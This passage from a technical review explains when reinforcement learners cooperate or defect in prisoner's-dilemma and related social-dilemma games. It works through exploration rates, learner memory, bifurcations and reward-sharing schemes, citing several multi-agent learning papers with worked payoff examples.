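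The runs with the floor match the formula more closely. With ε = 0.05, the formula predicts that cooperation dominates only at R = 48 and only if δ exceeds 0.74. If domination means a cooperation rate above 50%, this is correct in ten of the twelve games. One miss, R = 48 at δ = 0.75, is so close to the boundary that lowering R by 0.2 points would reverse the prediction. The more serious miss is at R = 40, where raising δ from 0.90 to 0.95 increased cooperation from 3% to 74%, although the formula predicts that cooperation doesn't dominate there at any δ. Both values of δ are above the range that Meylahn and Schäfer tested, and they had already found that the observed boundary moves away from the formula as δ rises. The learners in these runs also often ended up always cooperating, a strategy that the formula doesn't include.

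In the main runs, the largest difference between programs and people was at R = 40 and δ = 0.75. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are both equilibria there, and cooperation is risk dominant. People cooperated in 60% of their choices, but the programs cooperated in 0.35%, and 98.8% of the programs learned to always defect. Changing the starting estimates left the programs' cooperation rate at or below 0.5%, and giving them a memory of two rounds raised it to 2%. When exploration faded much more slowly, they didn't cooperate at all.

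This may be because win-stay lose-shift is only just an equilibrium in this game, with a gap of 1.25 points that is easy to reverse, while always defect has a gap of 13. Grim trigger would punish a defection four times as heavily as win-stay lose-shift, with a loss of 45 points, but these programs rarely learned it. People mostly cooperated by using grim trigger, tit-for-tat and variants of the two.

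Kasberger and colleagues also point out that people bring a lifetime of practice to the laboratory and can interpret each other's intentions. These advantages can't be the whole explanation. Only 37% of participants in the 2011 New York experiment, which used the same payoffs and δ, cooperated in the first round of their first game, and the rate rose as they played more games.

Fading exploration more slowly widened the difference in cooperation between games. Cooperation rose from 66% to 81% at R = 48 and δ = 0.9, but fell from 39% to about 20% at R = 40. One would expect this if exploration removes whichever strategies are less stable in each game. The learning rate α, which the gap formula leaves out, also mattered. In the four games with high R and high δ, about 70% of the programs learned to always defect at α = 0.05, compared with about 20% at higher rates.

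In one case, the programs cooperated less when the future counted for more. At R = 48, raising δ from 0.90 to 0.95 lowered their cooperation from 66% to 60%. The share that always defected stayed at about 3%, but the share playing win-shift lose-shift grew from 56% to 64%, and two programs playing this strategy cooperate only every other round. The human rate also fell, but only by one point, well within the variation between groups. With the 5% exploration floor, the same increase in δ raised the programs' cooperation from 84% to 92%, so the fall seems to come from fading exploration rather than patience.

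### How a pair gets out of mutual defection

Win-shift lose-shift is never an equilibrium when both players use it. After mutual defection, a player could defect on its cooperating partner and earn 50 instead of R, and two rounds later the pair would be back in the same situation. Kasberger and colleagues attribute the strategy to how learners leave mutual defection. While both defect, each learner's estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards the value of earning 25 forever. If it drops below the estimate for cooperating, the learner tries cooperation. If the partner switches at about the same time, both earn R, which raises the estimate for cooperating.

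*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves this and shows that the pair can go on to reach win-stay lose-shift. Both players share one table of estimates, start out always defecting, and have just defected on each other. At R = 40 and δ = 0.9, the following starting estimates would be suitable.

| Last round | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 360 | 380 |
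| Both defected | 300 | 310 |

After a round in which only one player cooperated, defecting must also have the higher estimate. Without exploration, the learners then go through three stages:

1. Both defect, and the estimate of 310 falls towards 25/(1−0.9) = 250. When it drops below 300, they start cooperating after mutual defection. They are now playing win-shift lose-shift.
2. They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 380 towards 321, which is what alternating is worth from that point. When it drops below 360, they go on cooperating after mutual cooperation. This is win-stay lose-shift.
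3. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 360 towards 40/(1−0.9) = 400, so cooperation continues.

The proof requires δ to exceed (T − R)/(R − P), the threshold for win-stay lose-shift to be an equilibrium. It also requires optimistic starting estimates within certain limits. In this example, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 250 and 321. Below 250, the learners never try cooperation. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 321 and 400, and above the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. Below 321, the pair can stay in the alternating stage. Raising R to 48 widens the two ranges to 250–359 and 359–480, so a higher reward also makes the conditions easier to meet.

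The guarantee is weaker when the learners explore. If ε and α are small enough, they reach either win-stay lose-shift or win-shift lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The gap formula predicts that defection dominates at R = 40, which is consistent with this result because the proof shows that learners with the right starting estimates can reach cooperation, while the formula concerns how much of their time they spend cooperating if they never stop exploring. In the accompanying simulations, cooperation disappeared when learners took the lower-valued action in 20% of rounds, which corresponds to ε = 0.4 in the other studies.

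A small neural network used in place of the table took the same path out of defection. It first trained against a random opponent, which taught it to always defect. It then played against itself while its exploration gradually decreased, and learned win-stay lose-shift.

The proof's main limitation, acknowledged in the paper, is that both players share one table of estimates. After mutual defection they always prefer the same action, so without exploration they switch to cooperation together. Learners with separate tables have to switch at about the same time by chance. If only one switches, it earns 12 points and its estimate for cooperating falls.

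Such coincidences should be even rarer when partners keep changing, and the rematching experiments are consistent with this. Kasberger and colleagues first divided training into many games of random length between the same two programs, and the results changed little. When they then drew each program's partner at random from a group of ten, cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48, and both win-shift lose-shift and win-stay lose-shift disappeared. Groups of ten also took longer to settle, and Kasberger and colleagues caution that the longer training may explain some of the difference.

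## Why can learners without memory cooperate, and why does it collapse?

Learners that store only one estimate per action can't punish a defection, yet pairs of them often cooperate for long stretches. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute this to how the two learners' estimates move together.

In their game, two players each start with 2 dollars and either put the money into a shared pool or keep it. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally. The payoffs are T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. Defecting earns 2 − g more than cooperating whatever the partner does, and mutual cooperation earns 2g − 2 more than mutual defection. Raising g therefore makes defection less tempting and mutual cooperation more valuable.

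### One cycle of cooperation and defection

At g = 1.8, the payoffs are T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learners give no weight to the future, so that each estimate is a running average of what the action has earned. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, each learner departs from its preferred action in 5% of rounds. A typical cycle has four steps:

1. Both learners cooperate, and their estimates for cooperating settle at about 3.5, slightly below 3.6 because the partner sometimes defects by accident. About once every twenty rounds, a learner defects at random and earns 3.8, which raises its estimate for defecting.
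2. One learner's estimate for defecting passes 3.5, and it starts to defect. Its partner now earns 1.8 by cooperating. Each such round lowers the partner's estimate for cooperating by about 0.05 × (3.5 − 1.8) = 0.085, so the partner soon defects too.
3. Both defect and earn 2. Each round lowers their estimates for defecting by about 0.075. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change, because they rarely cooperate.
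4. Within a few rounds, cooperating has the higher estimate again, and both go back to it.

The estimate for defecting falls quickly and recovers slowly. An accidental defection raises it by only 0.05 × (3.8 − 3.5) = 0.015, so it takes about 100 rounds of cooperation to make up for one round of mutual defection. The pair therefore spends most of its time cooperating.

Each learner's estimate of what cooperating earns comes almost entirely from rounds in which its partner also cooperated, because the two tend to switch actions at nearly the same time. They explore independently, but each one's payoff depends on both actions, so their estimates rise and fall together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link spontaneous coupling.

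The coupling disappears if the learner updates both estimates at the same speed. For example, after each round it could calculate what the other action would have earned against the partner's actual move. Defecting would earn 2 − g more every time. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such a learner ends up defecting in this game whatever algorithm its partner uses. This kind of updating also changes how pricing programs behave, as a later section describes.

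### How much cooperation, and at which payoffs

To find where cooperation appears, Banchio and Mantegazza let the updates become very small and very frequent, so that chance averages out. They also assume that both learners start with the same estimates. Cooperation can then persist only if

$$\varepsilon < 1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

The ratio under the root equals (T − R)/(T − P), which is the lowest δ at which grim trigger is an equilibrium. But the condition doesn't include δ, so learners that ignore the future can cooperate under the same conditions as patient ones. Their cooperation therefore doesn't depend on the threat of punishment.

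The table shows what the model predicts at different values of g. The last column is the share of time that cooperating is the learners' preferred action, if they start in the basin of attraction of cooperation.

| g | Gain from defecting | Gain from mutual cooperation | ε at which cooperation disappears | Time cooperating at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.095 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 86% |
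| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 99% |

At ε = 0.1, cooperation becomes possible when g reaches about 1.105. In this model, the share of time spent cooperating jumps to one half at that point instead of rising gradually from zero. In simulations with the same exploration rate, the learners settled on mutual defection only when g was low, and the share of time they spent cooperating was close to what the formula predicts.

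For the running example at ε = 0.05, the same equations predict that memoryless learners cooperate 93% of the time at R = 32, 98% at R = 40 and over 99% at R = 48. Raising R from 40 to 48 should therefore have little effect on how often they cooperate, unlike with the memory-one programs in the opening case. But cooperation can survive more exploration when R is higher. It disappears when ε reaches about 0.17 at R = 32, 0.34 at R = 40 and 0.51 at R = 48.

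These figures depend on the learners' starting estimates. Learners can still settle into mutual defection at every g, but the simulated learners started with estimates above the game's highest payoff, which encouraged them to try both actions. When the two learners start with different estimates, the model behaves chaotically, though Banchio and Mantegazza find that the estimates still circle a similar point.

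### Why long spells of defection return

With very small updates, chance can't push a pair of learners out of cooperation. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead keeps the updates at a fixed size. His learners have no memory and give no weight to the future. He looks for the stochastically stable outcomes, which are those where the learners spend nearly all their time as exploration becomes extremely rare.

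Under the ε-greedy rule, only mutual defection lasts. Once defection is fully established, each learner's estimate for cooperating has fallen to S. A learner that cooperates alone earns S again, so its estimate doesn't change. The estimate can rise only if both learners cooperate by accident in the same round, which has probability proportional to ε². Cooperation, however, can break down through a series of accidents by one learner at a time, each with probability proportional to ε. At ε = 0.1, a given learner has an accident in one round out of 20, and both have one together in one round out of 400. At ε = 0.01, the figures are one in 200 and one in 40,000.

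The coupling cycle can break down because a pair returns to cooperation only while the estimates for cooperating stay above P, the payoff from mutual defection. At g = 1.8 and α = 0.05, a learner would have to be exploited 42 times, with no mutual cooperation in between, before its estimate fell from 3.5 to below 2. At g = 1.2, seven times would be enough. Once the estimate falls that far, mutual defection no longer looks worse than cooperating, and a long spell of defection begins. The two analyses are therefore compatible, because slow learners can cooperate for a very long time at high g even if defection wins in the limit that Dolgopolov studies.

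His conclusion changes if the learners use the logit rule, also called softmax or Boltzmann exploration. The probability of choosing action a is then

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(a')/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Unlike an ε-greedy learner, a logit learner makes a mistake less often when the mistake looks more costly. As τ approaches zero, a pair that learns fast enough ends up cooperating if

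$$2(P-S) < R-P$$

Learners can leave mutual defection only if both cooperate by accident, even though cooperating looks worse to each by P − S. Only one has to defect by accident for them to leave mutual cooperation, but defecting can look worse by as much as R − P. The inequality compares these two obstacles. Unlike the grim-trigger threshold, which omits S, it omits T, because a learner finds out how much it can gain from a cooperator only after defecting on one.

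In the running example, P − S is 13, so R would have to exceed 51. That is above T, so the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Dolgopolov's logit learners therefore end up defecting at every R in that example. In the shared-pool game, cooperation can win once g exceeds 1.5.

Slower learning makes cooperation less likely, because a single accidental round of mutual cooperation no longer lifts the estimates above P. The pair then needs several such accidents, which are less likely than one. At g = 1.8, the predicted outcome switches from cooperation to defection when α falls from 0.017 to 0.016. Dolgopolov also shows that one learner with a low enough α can prevent cooperation, however fast its partner learns.

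### How an equilibrium can vanish

If the temperature stays above zero, logit learners never settle completely on one action. They can still reach a quantal response equilibrium, where each learner's choice probabilities are the logit response to the payoffs that the other's probabilities produce. A game can have several of these equilibria, and two can merge and disappear as the temperature changes. A change in the number or stability of equilibria is called a bifurcation.

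*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) shows how this can produce hysteresis. Its example is a coordination game, not a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose A or B and earn nothing unless their choices match. If both choose A, player 1 earns 10 and player 2 earns 2. If both choose B, player 1 earns 5 and player 2 earns 4. Player 2's temperature stays at 2, while player 1's rises from 1 to 5 and then returns to 1.

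| Player 1's temperature | Player 1 chooses A | Player 2 chooses A | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at the start | 5% | 14% | 4.2 and 3.3 |
| 5 | 57% | 43% | 3.7 and 1.5 |
| 1, restored | 99.7% | 73% | 7.3 and 1.5 |

The payoffs and settings are all the same at the end as at the start, but the players now mostly choose A. Together they earn more than before, although player 2 earns less than half of what it did.

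When player 1's temperature is 1, the game has three equilibria, in which player 1 chooses A 5%, 39% or 99.7% of the time. The middle one is unstable, so players who start slightly below it drift down to 5%, and players who start slightly above it drift up to 99.7%. As the temperature rises, the two lower equilibria move towards each other. They meet at a temperature of about 1.51, where player 1 chooses A about 26% of the time, and then both vanish. In the only remaining equilibrium, player 1 chooses A about 98% of the time, so play moves there. Lowering the temperature again brings back the two lower equilibria, but play stays near the upper one because it is already in that equilibrium's basin of attraction.

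This can't happen to the same kind of learner in a single round of the running example, because that game has only one quantal response equilibrium at any temperature. Coupling can't arise either, because the equations assume that each action's estimate keeps up with what the action would currently earn. But a repeated prisoner's dilemma can contain a coordination game. When grim trigger is an equilibrium, two players choosing between grim trigger and always defecting each do best by matching the other's choice.

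Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, work out where a temporary rise in exploration leads in two-player, two-action games. They use catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes in a system's parameters cause sudden changes in its behaviour. They plot the equilibria for every combination of the two players' exploration rates, forming a surface. Where the surface folds back on itself, a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge, and players who reach the fold have to move to another part of the surface.

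The effect of exploration depends on whether the players prefer the same outcome. If they do, enough exploration by even one of them moves the pair to the risk-dominant equilibrium, and it stays there after exploration fades. In Leonardos and Piliouras's stag hunt, both players earn 3 if they take a risky action together and 1.5 if they both play safe. A player that takes the risk alone earns nothing, while its partner earns 2. Playing safe is risk dominant, so a pair that starts out earning 3 each can end up earning 1.5 each after a temporary rise in exploration. Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that exploration can multiply or divide everyone's long-run payoff by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game.

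The choice between grim trigger and always defect has the same structure as the stag hunt, since both players prefer mutual cooperation. If logit learners chose between these two strategies at δ = 0.75, a temporary rise in exploration would again lead them to the risk-dominant one, which is grim trigger at R = 40 and always defect at R = 32. But the learners in most of the simulations choose single actions, so this result doesn't apply to them directly.

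If the players prefer different outcomes, the result depends on how much each explores and when. In the example from Yang and colleagues, player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B. With player 2's temperature at 2, raising player 1's temperature and then restoring it moves the pair to A. If player 2's temperature were below about 1.44, the same procedure would bring the pair back to B.

### Why the size of the payoffs matters

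Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the game-theoretic analysis. The thresholds for grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and risk dominance are all ratios of payoff differences, so the multiplier cancels out. It does affect logit learners. Their choices depend on their value estimates divided by the temperature, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving the temperature.

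Suppose a learner values its two actions at 50 and 40 and has a temperature of 10. It picks the better action 73% of the time. If all payoffs are ten times larger, the values become 500 and 400, and it picks the better action more than 99.99% of the time. If they are ten times smaller, it does so only 52% of the time. Switching the rewards from dollars to cents without adjusting the temperature therefore almost eliminates exploration.

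Near a bifurcation, such a change can also have lasting effects. Yang and colleagues describe it as a flat tax. An 80% tax leaves player 1 with a fifth of every payoff, which raises its effective temperature fivefold, from 1 to 5. The lower equilibria already vanish at a temperature of 1.51, so a temporary tax of slightly more than a third would move the pair permanently to A.

The ε-greedy rule depends only on which estimate is higher, so multiplying the payoffs has no effect if the starting estimates are multiplied by the same factor. If they aren't, the learners may start in a different basin. In the earlier example of memory-one learners escaping mutual defection, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started at 300. With doubled payoffs, it would have to start between about 500 and 642 for the learners to escape.

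### When exploration helps and when it hurts

Two papers from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about exploration in social dilemmas. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents whose actions affect a shared environment. While the environment is in good condition, they play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 0 and S = −1. If either defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each round. The agents see the condition of the environment but not each other's past moves, so defection reduces their later rewards only by degrading the environment.

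At δ = 0.9, cooperating is the better action if both agents cooperate more than about 48% of the time, and defecting is better below that rate. This makes the dilemma a coordination problem, in which a pair with a strong habit of defecting can get stuck. The exploration setting η works like a temperature. Solving the equilibrium condition that Geng and colleagues derive gives the following cooperation rates while the environment is in good condition.

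| η | Where a pair can end up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 5.5 | 51% |

When η reaches about 0.89, the equilibrium with little cooperation merges with an unstable one and disappears. Above that level, random cooperation is frequent enough to lift any pair past the 48% mark. A temporary increase in η would also work, because a pair that has learned to cooperate keeps doing so when η returns to 0.5. When η is very high, the agents choose almost at random, and the nearly complete cooperation disappears.

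Weng and Lee (2026) find in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that more exploration steadily reduces cooperation. They place 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D and S = −D, so a larger D increases both the temptation to defect and the loss from being exploited. All the agents share one neural network, which learns from everyone's experience. Each agent sees its own last action and those of its neighbours, so the agents aren't memoryless.

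Weng and Lee lowered the temperature gradually during training, then switched off learning and measured cooperation at a fixed temperature of 0.1. Networks trained with more exploration therefore cooperated less because of what they had learned, not because of extra randomness during the test. Averaged over 30 runs, cooperation fell smoothly as either exploration or D increased. The difference between the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting also shrank towards zero.

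The two set-ups differ in what the agents learn and in where they start. Geng and colleagues assume that value estimates adjust much faster than behaviour, so each agent knows what its actions are currently worth. Exploration can then move a pair out of defection without distorting the estimates. Weng and Lee's network has to learn those values from the experience of 900 agents whose behaviour keeps changing. Their agents also cooperate at low exploration, so exploration has no widespread defection to undo. In addition, their environment doesn't degrade after a defection.

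One of Weng and Lee's further experiments supports this explanation. They gave the network the current temperature and how far training had progressed, so that it could distinguish early, noisy rounds from later ones. With both signals, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased and even rose slightly. Another experiment, which split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, is harder to interpret. Cooperation partly recovered at high exploration, but the grouped agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee set the threshold for collapse at 15% cooperation, compared with 55% for the single network.

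## What happens when the reward function changes and the game does not?

The switches described so far came from changes in payoffs or learning settings. A designer can also leave both alone and change only the reward function. Two shops may have little control over what customers pay them, but whoever trains their pricing programs can reward each program for its own shop's profit, the shops' joint profit or its shop's lead over the rival.

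### Giving weight to the other agent's payoff

Suppose each agent's reward is 1−w times its own payoff plus w times the other's. At w = 0 it trains on its own payoff alone, and at w = 0.5 both agents train on the average of the two. When both take the same action, they earn the same payoff, so mixing leaves R and P unchanged. It changes only the two unequal payoffs, by moving them towards each other:

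$$T_w = T - w(T-S), \qquad S_w = S + w(T-S)$$

Against a cooperator, cooperating is the better reply in a single round once R exceeds T_w. Against a defector, it is the better reply once S_w exceeds P. Solving each condition for w gives two thresholds:

$$w > \frac{T-R}{T-S} \quad\text{(against a cooperator)}, \qquad w > \frac{P-S}{T-S} \quad\text{(against a defector)}$$

At R = 48, the two thresholds are 2/38 (about 0.05) and 13/38 (about 0.34). Below 0.05, the agents still face a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.05 and 0.34, they face a stag hunt, in which each does best by matching the other's action. Above 0.34, they face a harmony game, in which cooperating is better whatever the other does.

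At R = 32, the thresholds come in the opposite order. Cooperating with a defector becomes worthwhile at 0.34, but cooperating with a cooperator only at 0.47. Between those weights, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, which makes this a snowdrift game (or chicken). At w = 0.4, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets a reward of 34.8, and its victim gets 27.2. The defector would get only 32 by cooperating, and the victim 25 by defecting, so neither gains by switching. Their actual payoffs are still 50 and 12. A reward function intended to encourage cooperation can therefore make one-sided exploitation an equilibrium.

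| | R = 32 | R = 37 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Weight needed to cooperate with a defector | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Game between the two weights | snowdrift | none | stag hunt | stag hunt |

The closer together the thresholds are, the more abruptly reasoning players switch. In the stag hunt at R = 48, the minimum confidence in its partner's cooperation at which a player should cooperate falls from 84% at w = 0.1 to 49% at w = 0.2 and 15% at w = 0.3. Each extra 0.01 of weight lowers the required confidence by about 3.5 percentage points, compared with almost 13 points at R = 40. At R = 37, the stag hunt disappears, and the better action changes from defecting to cooperating at a single weight.

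Repetition lowers the weight needed for cooperation. Until w reaches the first threshold, mixing turns one prisoner's dilemma into another with a lower T and a higher S, so the earlier results for memory-one learners still apply. At R = 40, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, Meylahn and Schäfer's gap formula predicts that mutual defection dominates when w = 0, but the prediction reverses at a weight of about 0.15, well before the single-round dilemma ends at 0.26. An agent that adds a fifth of its partner's payoff to its own, as in the example near the start, has a weight of 1/6, which is past the point of reversal. The formula was less accurate at high δ, so the exact weight at which the prediction reverses is uncertain.

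### Rewarding agents for beating their rivals

A designer can also subtract part of the other agent's payoff. If each agent's reward is its own payoff minus s times the other's, mutual cooperation yields (1−s)R and mutual defection (1−s)P. Defecting on a cooperator yields T − sS. Putting these into the grim-trigger condition gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-sS-(1-s)R}{T-sS-(1-s)P}$$

At R = 48, this equals (2 + 36s)/(25 + 13s).

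| s | Lowest δ, R = 32 | Lowest δ, R = 40 | Lowest δ, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rivalry makes defection more tempting and mutual cooperation less valuable. At R = 48 and s = 0.5, a defector gains 20 points immediately instead of 2, and loses 11.5 in each later round instead of 23. At s = 1, the two players' rewards always sum to zero, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both yield 0, and no δ below 1 can sustain cooperation.

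Subtracting a tenth of the other player's payoff raises the required δ most where cooperation was easiest, by 0.13 at R = 48 compared with 0.04 at R = 32. Memory-one learners may be even more sensitive. At R = 48, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the gap formula predicts that cooperation dominates, but the prediction reverses when s reaches about 0.04.

### The whole range in one video game

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) reports an early test of the whole range from competition to cooperation, using the video game Pong. The researchers trained two deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate action values, to control the two paddles using only the images on the screen. A player that missed the ball always got a reward of −1, but the researchers varied the reward for scoring, ρ, from +1 to −1 in steps of 0.25.

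This matches the algebra above if missing the ball has a payoff of −1 and scoring has a payoff of 0. At ρ = 1, a player's reward is its own payoff minus its rival's. At ρ = 0, only its own payoff counts, and at ρ = −1, its rival's payoff counts as much as its own. A ρ of −0.5 corresponds to a mixing weight of w = 0.33, and a ρ of −0.75 to w = 0.43.

After 50 training periods of 250,000 steps each, the networks played ten test games at each value of ρ. The table shows some of the averages.

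| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rally length jumped from 6 hits to about 410 between neighbouring values of ρ, but other behaviour changed more gradually. As ρ fell from 1 to 0, the networks took longer and longer to serve, until they served only through random moves. As ρ fell from 0 to −0.5, they also hit fewer angled shots off the walls, while the rallies were still short.

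The players sustained long rallies by keeping both paddles at the top edge and hitting the ball horizontally. An endless rally is the best outcome for both players at every negative ρ, since it avoids all penalties. But if the players can't yet keep the ball in play, each does better by making the other miss and taking the smaller penalty. The jump therefore depends on whether training finds the cooperative strategy, as well as on whether that strategy yields more reward.

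Even at ρ = −0.75, the networks didn't always sustain long rallies. The standard deviation across the ten games was 535 hits, larger than the average. The journal version, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (2017), adjusted the rewards so that the overall strength of the training signal was the same at every ρ, and rallies still lengthened abruptly. But no values between −0.5 and −0.75 were tested, so the change could be either a true jump or a steep slope.

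### When cooperation is a skill

In Pong, a player has to learn both whether to cooperate and how. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) examined this difficulty in two games, changing the environment and the payoffs instead of the reward function. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a set time. Firing earns nothing directly, but removing the rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture is worth more if both wolves are nearby.

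After 40 million training steps, the agents in Gathering fired more often when apples regrew slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences in aggression appeared early in training and mostly persisted. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more when the group bonus or the capture radius was larger. Leibo and colleagues describe the direction of these shifts but don't identify a critical value, so we can't tell from their account whether either shift was abrupt.

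"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" compares Gathering and Wolfpack with the prisoner's dilemma. It pairs agents trained to be aggressive or peaceful in every combination and uses their average results to estimate the payoffs T, R, P and S. Most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken.

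Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Agents with a higher discount factor defected more in both games, although patience favours cooperation in the grim-trigger calculation. In Gathering, this is probably because an agent that removes a rival benefits only later, when it has the apples to itself. The four payoffs alone can therefore be a poor predictor of behaviour when an agent has to learn a long sequence of actions.

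### Penalising unequal rewards

Instead of sharing payoffs, a designer can penalise differences between them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of human fairness from economics. With two agents, the reward is

$$\text{own payoff} - a\,\max(\text{other}-\text{own},0) - b\,\max(\text{own}-\text{other},0)$$

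The weight a penalises an agent for earning less than the other, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and b penalises it for earning more, which they compare to guilt. With more than two agents, each penalty is an average over all the others. Agents may collect rewards at different times, so the method compares smoothed running totals.

In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt with weight b lowers the reward for exploiting a cooperator to T − b(T−S). An agent therefore needs a guilt weight of at least (T−R)/(T−S) to cooperate with a cooperator, the same as the mixing weight. Envy with weight a lowers the victim's reward to S − a(T−S), which makes cooperating with a defector even less attractive. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. At R = 48, these weights lower the reward for exploiting a cooperator to 48.1, still slightly above the 48 for mutual cooperation,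 and lower the victim's reward to −178.

Envy can still promote cooperation if agents can punish one another. In the Harvest game, five agents pick apples that regrow more slowly when fewer are left nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. An agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. A single envious agent fined the others enough to make the harvest sustainable, although the fines used up much of the group's reward. Guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it.

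In the Cleanup game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. Guilt was effective in this game, but envy wasn't. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently. But guilty agents had to make up a large part of the group, because selfish agents could easily exploit them.

In both games, delaying the penalties removed their benefit, which suggests that they work by giving agents an immediate signal about harm that would otherwise appear much later. Hughes and colleagues tried many values of a and b but report only the best ones, so their results don't show at what values cooperation begins or whether it begins abruptly.

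### How small a change is enough

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the smallest change that makes the best joint outcome an equilibrium. Each player's reward is its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of all players. The selfishness level is the lowest λ at which some equilibrium maximises that total. To find it, they divide what a player gains by deviating from the best outcome by what the group loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives

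$$\lambda^* = \frac{T-R}{2R-T-S}$$

The level λ is 9 at R = 32, 0.56 at R = 40 and 0.06 at R = 48. For two players, the formula w = λ/(1+2λ) converts these levels to mixing weights of 0.47, 0.26 and 0.05, at which cooperating becomes the better reply to a cooperator.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the selfishness level. The level is infinite for some games, such as Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. When the firms produce the output that maximises their joint profit, any one of them can earn noticeably more by producing slightly more, while the joint profit hardly falls. No finite λ therefore completely removes the incentive to produce more.

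Sharing can have a substantial effect even when the level is infinite. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their total output. Without sharing, they earn 0.222 together in equilibrium, while the maximum joint profit is 0.25. At λ = 1, which corresponds to w = 1/3, they earn 0.245, or 82% of the way from the equilibrium profit without sharing to the joint maximum. This total includes only the firms' profits, so for buyers the change is a move towards collusion.

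A low selfishness level also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since it requires only one good equilibrium. At R = 48, mutual defection remains an equilibrium until w reaches 0.34. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) takes a related approach, measuring how much of its own reward each player can keep while the group still resolves the dilemma. It defines a symmetrical self-interest level, where everyone exchanges the same proportion of their reward, and a general one, where transfers can differ between players. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the smallest transfers for the general version.

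*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the symmetrical measure to games whose state changes as agents act. Each agent keeps a share k of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The dilemma counts as resolved when every agent prefers to cooperate. In the running example, k can be at most 0.66 if agents must prefer cooperation whatever the other player does. Raising R from 40 to 48 cuts the selfishness level from 0.56 to 0.06 but leaves this maximum k, the self-interest level, unchanged, because it does not reduce the loss from cooperating with a defector.

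Cooperation can also increase in steps. In one of the paper's examples, players contribute to a public fund that multiplies the money and divides it equally. The multiplier is higher for the first part of each contribution than for the rest. With four players and multipliers of 3 and 2, a player contributes nothing if k is above 3/4, only the first part if k is between 1/2 and 3/4, and everything if k is below 1/2. A small change in k therefore has no effect unless it crosses 1/2 or 3/4, where contributions change sharply.

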